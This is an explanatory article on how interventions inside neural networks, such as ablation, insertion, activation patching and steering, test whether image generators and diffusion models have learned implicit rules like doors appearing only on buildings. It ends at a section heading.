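# What interventions reveal about a model's implicit world rules

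## Learned world rules and how internal features are forced

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that draws pictures of churches. When they switched on the same twenty "door" units at a spot in a wall and at a spot in the sky, a door appeared only in the wall.

Nobody had programmed that difference. The network had learned from photographs in which doors appear on buildings, and some part of its later computation applied this regularity to a case that the researchers had forced on it. A *world rule* is a constraint on which situations can occur, or on how one situation leads to the next. For example, doors belong on buildings, and in the board game Othello a player may only place a disc where it traps some of the opponent's. The rule is *implicit* if a network's behaviour conforms to it although nobody wrote it down for the network. Researchers can look for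 such rules in a network's outputs, but the outputs alone don't show how the network arrived at them. An *intervention* instead overwrites some of the numbers inside the network in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the calculation continue from the altered values.

### What there is to overwrite

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using *weights* fixed by training, usually applies a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative numbers to zero, and passes on a new list. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its *activations*, which change with the input, unlike the weights. A *unit* is one neuron or channel of a layer. In image networks it is typically a channel, a small grid with one activation for each region of the picture, so an experimenter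 can raise the unit's value in the top left corner without changing it elsewhere.

The church network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, layer by layer. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from photographs, and the generator's weights shift towards producing images that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. The generator is useful for interventions because it can be split at any layer. The early part computes a set of activations from the random numbers, and the late part computes the image from those activations and nothing else. Bau and colleagues point out that the activations at the split must therefore contain whatever determines whether the picture will show a door, and that the open question is *how* they contain it.

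Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and its basic training task is to predict the next token. Researchers have trained transformers on game transcripts in the same way, with moves in place of words. Each token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, which at first represents the token without its context. Each layer then adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones, in a model that predicts what comes next), and the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

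Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Something that layer 5 added can therefore still be there at layer 20. Later layers can also add it again, which makes it harder to overwrite.

Experimenters look for a *feature*, an internal variable that tracks something we can name. Sometimes a single unit represents the feature, but many neurons respond to several things that have no obvious connection. Researchers therefore often look for a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many units, and measure its strength by projecting the activations onto it. Directions work well enough that most of the methods below assume them, though Barez and colleagues also list features that directions describe badly.

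### Storing a state, using it, having a rule

Arguments about whether networks contain "world models" tend to conflate three claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers an example that helps separate them, a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a network that drives its motors. The *world state* is the robot's position in the living room.

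The weakest claim is that the network *stores* the state. Li and colleagues define this as there being a simple function of the activations that gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complex enough one could work out the position from almost anything. They add that an equally simple function of the raw camera image should not give the position, because then finding it in the activations would not show that the network had worked it out.

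*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that recovers the state of affairs in short synthetic stories from the middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with 98.1% accuracy. The same kind of decoder reached 98.5% when it received only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which carry no context. The decoder could add up the events itself as it went through the story, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the language model was tracking them.

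The stronger claim that a network *uses* the state requires causal evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron in it tracked whether the review was favourable. When Radford's team held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron controls one aspect of the output but does not determine the next character, so it is an incomplete model of the reviewer. A network can also store a state without using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that language models cannot reliably use the representations they form from a prompt, and argues that inert representations should not count as a world model.

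A further claim is that the network has a *rule* governing the state. This requires more than knowing where the vacuum cleaner is. The network must also know, for example, that the vacuum cleaner cannot be inside the sofa, or that "forward" moves it forward. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) includes them, writing the next state as a function of the current state and the action, and sets two conditions. The first is that the model should recover the full state from what it observes. A network that meets this condition could still fail the second, which is that predicting forward from its encoded state should give the same result as letting the world move on and encoding what actually happened.

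(The door rule is of a slightly different sort. It concerns what can appear together in one scene, and no time passes. The distinction between state and rule survives, since a generator could have perfectly good features for doors and for sky and nothing that keeps them apart.)

Changing a model's stored state in many ways, and checking that the output changes each time as the rule requires, gives better evidence of a learned rule than correct behaviour on familiar cases. This is especially true for states where the rule and a memorised habit would produce different outputs. Correct behaviour alone is not enough because memorisation can also produce it. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

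### Why a probe is not enough

The standard tool for finding a stored property is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read the property from activations. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. If half the units in a layer encode the robot's position and the motors depend only on the other half, the probe will score perfectly even though the encoded position affects nothing. A probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property.

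These possibilities have been observed in trained models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle both images and text. A probe at the key layers was informative in both, but forcing one direction there had a clear, spatially selective effect in Chameleon-7B (33.2 percentage points) and none distinguishable from chance in BAGEL.

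A probe's weights may mix features the network uses with features it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated these in a model judging factual statements. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses a stored property, because it changes that property while holding the input fixed. If the output changes, the altered activations affect it. But an intervention alone shows that a place in the network matters without showing what information it carries, so a convincing case usually needs a probe as well.

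### The experiment in five steps

Interventions on image generators, game players and language models differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them follow the same plan:

1. Locate a feature. Bau and colleagues compared each unit's grid with an automatic outline of the objects in the picture. To find a direction, one can train a probe, or take the average activations for one kind of input and subtract the average for another.
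2. Choose a value to force. It might be zero, the feature's average, the level it reaches when the thing is really there, or something well beyond that.
3. Choose where, and in which layers. "Where" is a region of an image or a token position in a text. In a transformer, Li and colleagues warn, an effective edit may need changes at several layers, because several of them take from the residual stream and add to it.
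4. Run the remaining layers with their weights untouched. If the network has learned what goes with what, this is where the learning acts on the altered numbers.
5. Measure the output against what the rule would require.

For a simulator that predicts one moment after another, the fourth step can go on for a long time. Each prediction becomes the basis of the next, in a sequence called a *rollout*. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) examines whether a compact edit can both start an altered course of events and keep it going.

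The fifth step distinguishes a test for a rule from a test for a feature. Getting a door in a wall shows only that the units produce doors. To test the rule, the experimenter makes the identical change in places where the rule implies different outcomes, having worked out those outcomes beforehand. A common measure is the *average causal effect*, the mean difference in output between runs with the feature forced on and runs with it forced off. Averaging over whole images would combine the results for wall and sky, so Bau and colleagues also broke down the effect of insertion by background. The experiment also needs a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen units, since disturbing a network almost anywhere may have some effect.

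### Four ways to force a feature

*Ablation* switches a feature off, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the feature is a direction in activation space, ablation subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. If the output then loses a property, the feature was necessary for that property on those inputs. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the feature and have a second copy of it elsewhere.

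*Insertion* switches a feature on where it was not active. To insert doors, Bau and colleagues set the units to their mean value for doors. Insertion is useful for finding prohibitions because it puts a thing where a rule would exclude it.

*Activation patching* overwrites activations in one run with values cached from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the researcher runs a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then one about the Colosseum, and copies part of the first run into the second to see whether this restores the answer "Paris". The score is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is the probability of "Paris" in that run and "corrupted" means the unpatched Colosseum run. A score near 1 means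 the copied part was enough to restore the answer.

*Steering* adds a direction, scaled by a chosen strength, to the model's existing activations. The direction, or *steering vector*, is often the average activation for a wanted behaviour minus the average for an unwanted one. Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences behaviour causally, but Barez and colleagues caution that adding it may change several features at once or work through an unintended route.

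Any of the four can be used for a *state edit*, an attempt to make the network's internal record describe a different world state, such as a board with one disc changed.

### Unusual inputs and unusual internal values

An input is *in-distribution* when its kind was common in the training data and *out-of-distribution* when its kind was absent or very rare. Quanta Magazine described a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets, which made the task out-of-distribution without changing the network.

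Interventions can also produce an *off-distribution activation*, an internal value that no ordinary input would produce. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts how Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The question was ordinary, but no ordinary text would have driven the feature so high.

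Even forcing a feature to an ordinary value may give the later layers a combination of activations they never received in training. Door units at their usual door level are unremarkable, and so are the activations that go with sky, but the two may never have occurred together at one spot. So when forcing door units in the sky produces no door, the reason is unclear. The later layers may have learned that doors do not go there, or they may have no particular response to a combination they never received. Bau and colleagues wrote that the choice of a door can be "vetoed later", but that they could not yet say how the network suppresses the signal.

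Experimenters can keep interventions closer to the activations a model normally produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends replacing activations with ones from other real inputs, which disturbs the data distribution less than zeros or noise. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) checks whether a steering vector still works when it is no larger than the change that a real difference between prompts would cause. But among activations that real inputs produce, a feature the network uses and one that merely accompanies it may always rise and fall together, so Li and colleagues suggest testing causal claims outside that range as well.

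## Placing and removing objects in image-generating networks

Bau and colleagues ran the door experiment on a Progressive GAN that produces images of 256 by 256 pixels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) repeated it with a simpler way of choosing which units to force. Both versions intervene at the fourth layer, where the output is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 activations at each location. Each location corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels in the final image. About ten more layers turn the grid into that image.

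### Finding the units for an object

Generated pictures come without labels, so the experimenters needed an automatic way to find the doors. They used a segmentation network, a separate model that assigns every pixel to a class such as door, sky or tree. It was trained on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, and distinguishes 336 object classes.

To compare a unit with a class, they enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the picture, marked the area where the activation exceeded a threshold, and checked how well that area coincided with the pixels the segmenter called "door". The score is the *intersection over union*, counted over a large sample of pictures:

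IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

A perfect match would score 1, but the scores in practice look low. A unit that matched dining tables reached 0.34, about what two areas of equal size get when they share half their surface. That is respectable for such a coarse grid, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material and viewing angle, so the unit was not responding to one fixed pattern of pixels. Bau and colleagues set the threshold at the level where the marked area carried the most information about the class. In 2020 they simplified this to the level that a unit exceeds at only 1% of locations.

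The labels were also checked against human judgments. Annotators looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator, and for 201 units at least half of them agreed on a word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201, and most raters accepted the label in 149 cases. Some of the units it missed responded to things missing from the segmenter's vocabulary, such as the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures.

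Units that match whole objects are common only in the middle of the network. The first layer of the living-room generator had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onward, units matched edges, materials and colours. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, found a similar order in StyleGAN, a later design, by shifting the random code that each layer receives. Early layers mostly set the layout of the scene, middle layers the objects, and late layers the lighting and colour scheme. An edit at layer 4 therefore comes early enough to affect whole objects, but probably after earlier layers have set part of the layout.

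### Forcing units on and off

To find out whether the matching units actually produce doors, Bau and colleagues split the activations of the layer into the part they force (certain units at certain locations) and everything else. If *f* stands for the remaining layers, the two edited pictures are

x_on = f(k, everything else)

x_off = f(0, everything else)

Here *k* is the units' average level for doors. The average causal effect of a set of units on a class is then

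δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where *s* records whether the segmenter finds the class at the forced place, and *E* is the average over random pictures and locations. Bau and colleagues divide by how common the class is, so that they can compare doors with trees. Since δ compares "on" with "off" rather than with the untouched picture, it combines two abilities. A set of units could earn a good score by reliably removing existing doors even if it seldom added new ones.

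There are more than 10^35 ways to choose which 20 of the 512 units to force, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1. At 0 the unit keeps its own value *r*, and at 1 it is forced completely. The unit's value is αk + (1 − α)r in the "on" picture and (1 − α)r in the "off" picture. Because the output changes smoothly with α, gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers together. It starts from numbers proportional to each unit's IoU score and maximises δ minus a penalty on their overall size, which favours using few units. The researchers then keep the 20 highest numbers and set the rest to zero. They used 20 units for every class and generator so that the results could be compared on equal terms.

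Doors are rare, so most locations would have given the optimiser no useful information. The experimenters therefore trained on an equal mix of locations that already had a door and locations without one where a door appeared when they set all 512 units to their door averages. They sampled locations uniformly for the final measurements, which therefore included the sky. But they had chosen the units for their performance at locations where an intervention could have an effect.

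### Where doors appear

When the 20 door units were forced to the same values at a single location, the result depended heavily on what was already there. The generator drew a different door on each of five buildings, with a size, angle, material and style that suited the building. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues describe the same units producing a big, heavy door facing left in a large stone wall and a small curtain door facing right in a little hut. If a door was already present, the edit could enlarge it.

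Forcing the door units on produced no door at most locations and had almost no effect in trees or sky. Doors appeared only on buildings, and the best locations had bricks or a window. A window is a plausible site for a door because it is already an opening in a wall and is about the right size.

The 2020 version confirms the pattern with a somewhat different method. Bau and colleagues dropped the optimisation, took the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors, and forced each to its own threshold level instead of the door average. They tried every location in 10,000 generated pictures, a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of windows, and "nearly impossible" to add in trees or sky. The finding is therefore a very low success rate, although the 2018 paper called such edits not possible. The web page also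 says only that they will "typically" do nothing.

### What happens to the edit in later layers

Bau and colleagues also measured how inserting the door units at individual locations in layer 4 changed the activations in every later layer, scaling each unit's change by that unit's usual size. The effect grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, an edit near a building had a larger effect than the same edit near trees or sky.

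Bau and colleagues left open how the later layers suppress the signal, but "suppress" may be the wrong word. The measurements show only that a small change grows more in some surroundings than in others. Nearby sky features could be cancelling the door signal, which would be active suppression, or the signal could need support from wall features to grow, which the sky lacks. Both would count as learned regularities, because in both cases the surroundings determine whether a door appears. If sky features cancel the signal, removing them should be enough to get a door into the sky, whereas if the signal needs support, the experimenter would have to add some wall.

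Bau and colleagues screened possible training locations by overwriting all 512 units at each one, so nothing of the sky remained at a sky location. They added this step because doors will not appear in most regions of sky, grass and trees. If most sky locations still failed the screen, whatever prevented the door must have come from neighbouring locations or from the position in the frame. They do not report how many sky locations failed.

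Position is a plausible rival explanation. A convolutional layer computes each location's new values from a small neighbourhood. At the border of the picture, part of that neighbourhood is missing, so the network fills the gap with zeros. In *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that these zeros provide later computation with information about where a location lies relative to the edges. When they removed the zeros from a StyleGAN2 generator and gave it a uniform starting grid, it covered the whole picture with one colour or pattern. They found that Progressive GANs also depend on the zeros, more than they had expected. On an 8 by 8 grid, no location is more than four steps from the padding.

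Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so the failure to add doors in the sky may partly reflect a rule against doors near the top of the frame, which is a much less interesting regularity. The failure to add doors in trees suggests that position isn't the only factor, since trees often stand beside a church at the height of its doors. Comparing wall, tree and sky locations at the same height would show how much of the effect is due to position.

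### What "a door cannot appear in the sky" means

The size and strength of the edit limit what the door result can support. The experimenters forced one location out of 64, and the neighbouring locations still represented sky. A larger patch, or the same units at twice the level, might have given a different result. The 2020 version used another level and got the same pattern, but neither version raised the strength step by step to see whether a door would eventually appear. GAN Paint, a demonstration program in which users brush door units across a picture, provides some informal evidence about larger patches. Bau and colleagues warn its users that no door will appear in many places.

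The result may also depend on how the units were chosen. The optimisation favoured units that make doors where doors are possible, in practice on buildings. If the generator had other units that could start a door elsewhere, the procedure did not select for them. Choosing units by IoU has the same problem, because the doors used for matching are also on buildings.

A third possible explanation is that the segmenter used to detect objects misses some of them. Its accuracy is modest, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects, and Bau and colleagues note that it can perform poorly on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a segmenter of the same design, also trained on ADE20K, by erasing one object from a photograph and checking the labels of the others. Erasing the cars noticeably changed the labelling of roads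 in 21% of cases and of sidewalks in 22%. Erasing a plant changed the labelling of its pot in half of the cases, often to "trash can". A segmenter that relies this much on context might well miss a door in the sky. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because activations traced through the later layers also show a weaker effect near sky, and that measurement does not depend on recognising a door.

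In one church generator, an experimenter can set 20 particular units at one location of layer 4 to a typical door level and leave everything else unchanged. If that location shows sky, the final picture almost never gains pixels that a segmenter labels as door. This is good evidence that the computation after layer 4 responds differently to the same door signal depending on its surroundings or position. However, some other setting of layer 4 might still produce a door in the sky, and the later layers might simply fail to respond to an unfamiliar combination of activations.

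### Removing objects

Turning units off tests a different kind of rule, about what a scene must contain. In a network that generates images of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues set 20 units to zero across the whole image for each of five object classes. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Zeroing 20 units out of 512 is not disruptive in itself. In a related experiment, researchers measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs; a lower score is better. Zeroing 20 random units barely changed the FID, from 43.16 to 43.17. Zeroing 20 units chosen because they caused visible flaws improved it to 27.14.

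An object can be easy to remove from one kind of scene and hard to remove from another. Bau and colleagues repeated the window experiment on generators for five kinds of scene, choosing a new set of 20 units for each. Windows could be removed cleanly from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs had been in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting.

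Their hypothesis is that resistance reflects how much choice the generator has learned to have about an object. A conference room is defined by its chairs, they write, so the chairs have to stay. And since modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, the generator "seems to have caught on to that pattern". (The generator saw photographs and not building codes, so the pattern it could catch on to is how often bedroom photographs include a window.)

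A simpler explanation is that 20 units were too few. In the dining-room generator, 31 units of one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator 65 units matched sofas. If the conference-room generator uses as many units for chairs, zeroing 20 leaves many others working, and the chairs should shrink without vanishing, as they did. Church pictures also suggest this explanation, because trees don't define a church, yet when Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees, the number of tree pixels fell by only 53.3%. In a kitchen generator, they also found pictures with large windows in which the unit they had identified as a window unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw windows too.

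*BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test of the hypothesis, although it was built as an editing tool. Its generator works in two stages. One network turns random numbers into a short list of "blobs", ellipses that each have a position, a size and a description of their content. A second network, adapted from StyleGAN2, draws the picture from them. During training, individual blobs came to represent individual objects without any labels. Deleting the bed's blob gives a bedroom without a bed and leaves the other furniture in place, although such rooms are extremely rare in the training photographs. If defining objects were hard to remove, the bed should have been the hardest object to take out of a bedroom. Deleting the remaining furniture as well gives empty rooms.

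That is strong evidence against a general link between what defines a scene and what an experimenter can remove. It doesn't quite refute the hypothesis for Progressive GANs, because BlobGAN's design pushes each object into its own blob, which makes removal easy. Another result in the same paper favours a version of Bau and colleagues' idea. When Epstein and colleagues deleted blobs at random during training, the model got worse. They explain that some objects have to be present in some scenes (a kitchen is unlikely to lack a refrigerator), so the network responded by spreading each object over several blobs. Perhaps ordinary generators similarly use more units for objects that a scene can't do without. The "too few units" and "no choice" explanations would then describe the same fact. One could test this by zeroing more and more units until an object disappears, and comparing the number needed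 with how often the object appears in the training photographs.

Setting the tree units to zero also made walls and windows appear where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed parts of the building that would not be visible in the final picture, and they take this as a sign of a structured model of the scene. But the remaining layers may instead create the wall once the tree signal is gone, filling the gap from the building on either side as photo-editing software fills a hole. In that case, the generator has still learned that walls continue, but it never stored a hidden wall. Turning off the nearby building units along with the tree units might distinguish these explanations, since a stored wall should survive at least partly.

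### Changing the placement rule itself

These experiments all leave the weights unchanged, but in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues changed the weights of a single layer, so that every picture the generator produced afterwards followed a different rule.

Their method treats a layer as a memory. The list of activations at one location entering the layer is a *key*, *k*, and the small patch of activations that the layer writes in response is a *value*, *v*. Ignoring the layer's nonlinear steps, its weights form a matrix *W* with

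v ≈ Wk

Keys are similar wherever the content is similar. The tops of domes, for instance, have much the same key in many different pictures. To make domes come out as trees, one needs new weights that return tree features *v** for the dome key *k**, while changing the response to all other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

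W_new = W_old + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k*

The matrix *C* summarises how keys normally vary and go together. For any key *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ multiplied by the number dᵀk. So *d* determines which places the edit affects, and Λ determines what it adds there. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning that two lists of numbers specify it completely. Real layers have nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep *d* and find Λ by optimisation.

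A user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few places where the same change should apply. The computation takes about eight seconds. After a hat was pasted on one horse and the heads of four others were marked, the generator put hats on horses in many poses and sizes, though horses wearing hats appeared in neither its training photographs nor its earlier output. In a church generator, the researchers replaced domes with spires and, separately, with trees, and measured 10,000 pictures each time. According to the segmenter, 92% of dome pixels changed correctly for spires and 49% for trees. Retraining all the weights towards the same goals changed only 41% and 10% correctly, and it altered the rest of the picture far more.

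The gap between 92% for the spire edit and 49% for the tree edit has several possible causes, which these figures can't separate. The model may be less able to generate an absurd combination such as a tree on top of a tower. The tree edit also used only a rank-one change, while the spire edit used a rank-ten change. Finally, the results were again judged by a segmenter, which may be less likely to recognize a tree in that position.

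The successful cases bear on the door experiment. The 2020 study of units concludes that the generator has learned a structure that keeps it from rendering nonsense such as a door in a tree. Trees growing out of towers are similar nonsense, but when the seventh layer of the church generator is edited to produce tree features there, the later layers draw them. Those layers therefore don't act as a general filter for plausibility. The regularity about what belongs on top of a tower seems to be stored largely in one layer's output for one kind of key, and a small change is enough to replace it. However, this was a StyleGAN2 generator, and the published edits don't include a door in the sky. The older generator's regularity about doors might be spread over several layers and harder to overwrite.

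The experiment with reflections combines both techniques. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, forcing window units on adds windows to a wall and brightens the reflections on shiny tabletops. Forcing them off dims the reflections. Bau and colleagues generated 15 scenes, each with and without windows, and searched for a rank-one change to the weights that would swap the bright and dim reflections. The best change was in layer 6. After the edit, the same units still produced windows, but the tabletops grew darker when windows were added and brighter when they were removed. Only the weights had changed, so the link between windows and reflections must run through the part of layer 6 that was edited. The published evidence for the reversal is a set of example pictures, with no success rate. Still, the design is better than the door experiment's at locating a rule, because it changes the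 rule and then shows that the same intervention has the opposite effect.

### Later generators

The door result rests on one church generator. Work on other GANs has repeated parts of the approach, most often the claim that a few internal variables control one kind of object. In the rewriting study, Bau and colleagues tried zeroing units in StyleGAN2, whose church pictures sometimes carry imitation watermarks. Out of 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units removed all the middle watermarks and left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 at the bottom, but other parts of the pictures began to change. A rank-one edit of the weights removed every watermark. Zeroing units therefore also works in the newer StyleGAN2, but less cleanly than the rank-one edit, which changes a direction spanning many units.

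*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found finer control in StyleGAN2 by adjusting the channels that set the style of each feature map. In a generator of cars, 913 channels had a localised effect, a third of them on windows and over a quarter on wheels, and each appeared to control a single attribute. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues looked for groups of internal variables that can be manipulated together, in generators that included BigGAN, and used the groups for targeted edits. Both papers show that internal variables can be used to control features of an image, but neither tested object placement, so they leave open whether the surroundings can override that control.

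BlobGAN comes closest to testing placement in a newer generator. Epstein and colleagues could move beds and dressers around freely, and they could copy a ceiling fan's blob to a second position to get a room with two ceiling fans, which the training data would not suggest. Placement worked less well when they took the position and size of a bed from one room and imposed them on another room chosen at random. The bed-labelled areas before and after overlapped by 52.6%, compared with 60.0% when they first searched for a room that was compatible with such a bed according to the generator's own layout network. The pictures were also less realistic, with an FID of 10.88 in random rooms and 7.12 in compatible ones. For windows, the overlap was 17.4% in random rooms and 27.2% in compatible ones. In the mismatched rooms, objects appeared, vanished, turned or came out deformed.

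The surroundings therefore affect an imposed object in BlobGAN too, but the effect is a matter of degree. Many unfamiliar arrangements come out well, and poor fits usually produce a damaged object or a changed room, where the church generator would have drawn nothing. BlobGAN also divides the work differently, with a layout network that proposes arrangements that go together and a drawing network that will render many that don't. An experimenter who edits the blobs therefore bypasses much of what the model learned about where things belong.

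## Editing scenes in diffusion models and learned simulators

The church generator computes its picture in a single pass, so a forced door signal only has to survive that pass to appear in the picture. Diffusion models and learned simulators run the same network many times, each time starting from the previous output, so an edit has to survive repeated processing by the same weights.

### Networks that run on their own output

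A *diffusion model* turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Its training examples come from the opposite process, which takes a real image x₀ and mixes in noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as *t* grows, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t, the step number and usually a text prompt, and it learns to predict the noise ε. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and feeds the result back to the network. Stable Diffusion, an open-source text-to-image model, does this with a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels.

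A *learned simulator*, or world model, predicts what happens next in an environment such as a video game. It encodes recent observations in an internal state, combines that state with the player's action, and computes the next state and usually the next frame. To look further ahead, it runs on its own predictions in a rollout. The steps of a diffusion model all refine one picture, while the steps of a simulator follow time in the game. (Some simulators have both kinds of step, because they draw each new frame by diffusion.)

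### Moving an object before it is visible

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether Stable Diffusion internally represents which pixels belong to the main foreground object and how far away each part of the scene is. The version they studied was trained on images without depth information. They generated pictures in 15 steps, labelled the finished pictures with two ready-made vision models, and trained a linear probe for each property at every step in each of 16 self-attention layers, where every location exchanges information with all the others. After they discarded unsuitable pictures, 246 remained for training the probes and 371 for testing.

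They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step, while the best probe on a network with random weights reached 0.30. The score was already 0.84 at step 5. At step 2, a probe could roughly outline the object, although the picture still looked like noise and the vision model that had supplied the labels found no object in it.

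Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by shifting the foreground outline of each 512-pixel-wide test picture by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in five different ways. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe, with its weights fixed, output the shifted outline. They adjusted only the self-attention layers in the second half of the network, and only during the first five of the 15 steps.

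The foreground objects in the finished pictures overlapped the shifted outlines with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. Similar edits to the depth map in the first three steps reduced the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63. So the later steps built the scene around the altered layout. Editing more steps made almost no further difference, and editing only late steps could not move the object effectively.

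The shifts were random, however, and the published scores combine all 1,855 of them. A 100-pixel shift might leave a car on the road if it moves down, but put it in the sky if it moves up. If only the implausible shifts failed, a median of 0.69 would not show it. A simple way to look for a placement rule would be to sort the existing results by whether the new position was plausible.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues added objects by copying an object's outline to another part of the internal depth map. A second object appeared there, and increasing its depth value moved it into the distance. They also shrank the copied outline to match, because objects look smaller as they move away. This kept the edit coherent, but they did not test the most informative case, in which the outline stays at full size. The model might then have shrunk the object itself, drawn a giant in the distance,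 or ignored the depth value. The researchers prepared only a handful of examples, by hand, and gave no success rate.

### How late a concept can enter a picture

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied when a concept can still be added to an image, without directly changing any internal feature. They started a model on one prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched partway through to a prompt that also included the concept "old". A vision-language model then judged whether the concept appeared in the finished picture. They repeated this with 100 random seeds for every possible switching point to estimate the probability that a concept introduced at that point would appear. The study covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in five image models. The researchers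 excluded seeds that produced the concept without a switch.

Weather, season, time of day and style became fixed earliest. Age and gender usually became fixed around the middle, and accessories later still. In Stable Diffusion XL, switching to a prompt with an accessory still worked about half the time after 59% of the denoising steps. Removing a concept by switching back to the plainer prompt tended to stop working considerably earlier than adding one.

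The deadline also depended on the surroundings. A horse had to enter a living room earlier than a cat did. This alone is weak evidence for a rule about where animals belong, since a horse takes up more of the picture and may need to be there before the layout settles. Sammani and colleagues also compared the same concept across different settings. Medical scrubs could enter a hospital scene later than a street scene, while the order was reversed for a suit. A baby could enter later at a playground than at a bus stop, and a teenager later at the bus stop. Object size can't explain these reversals, nor can one setting being easier to edit in general.

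These results could partly come from the vision-language model used as the judge, which may recognise faint scrubs more readily in a hospital if it relies on context. Four such models gave closely matching curves for animals, so an error peculiar to one model is unlikely, but all four could share the same bias.

Earlier switches also change the rest of the picture more. Switching at the point where 30% of insertions succeed produced an edited picture with a similarity of 0.93 to the unedited one, compared with 0.77 at the earlier point where 90% succeed. Early switches may therefore get the horse into the living room partly because the model can still change the room.

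None of this work measures where an object can be placed. Chen and colleagues chose positions but did not compare plausible positions with implausible ones. Sammani and colleagues compared usual and unusual contexts, but their yes-or-no question does not record the object's location. They also mapped which parts of a picture the model associated with the inserted word, but only for a few examples and without measurements. A counterpart to the door experiment would move the same object the same distance, at the same denoising step, to places where it belongs and places where it doesn't.

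### What persistence adds to the test

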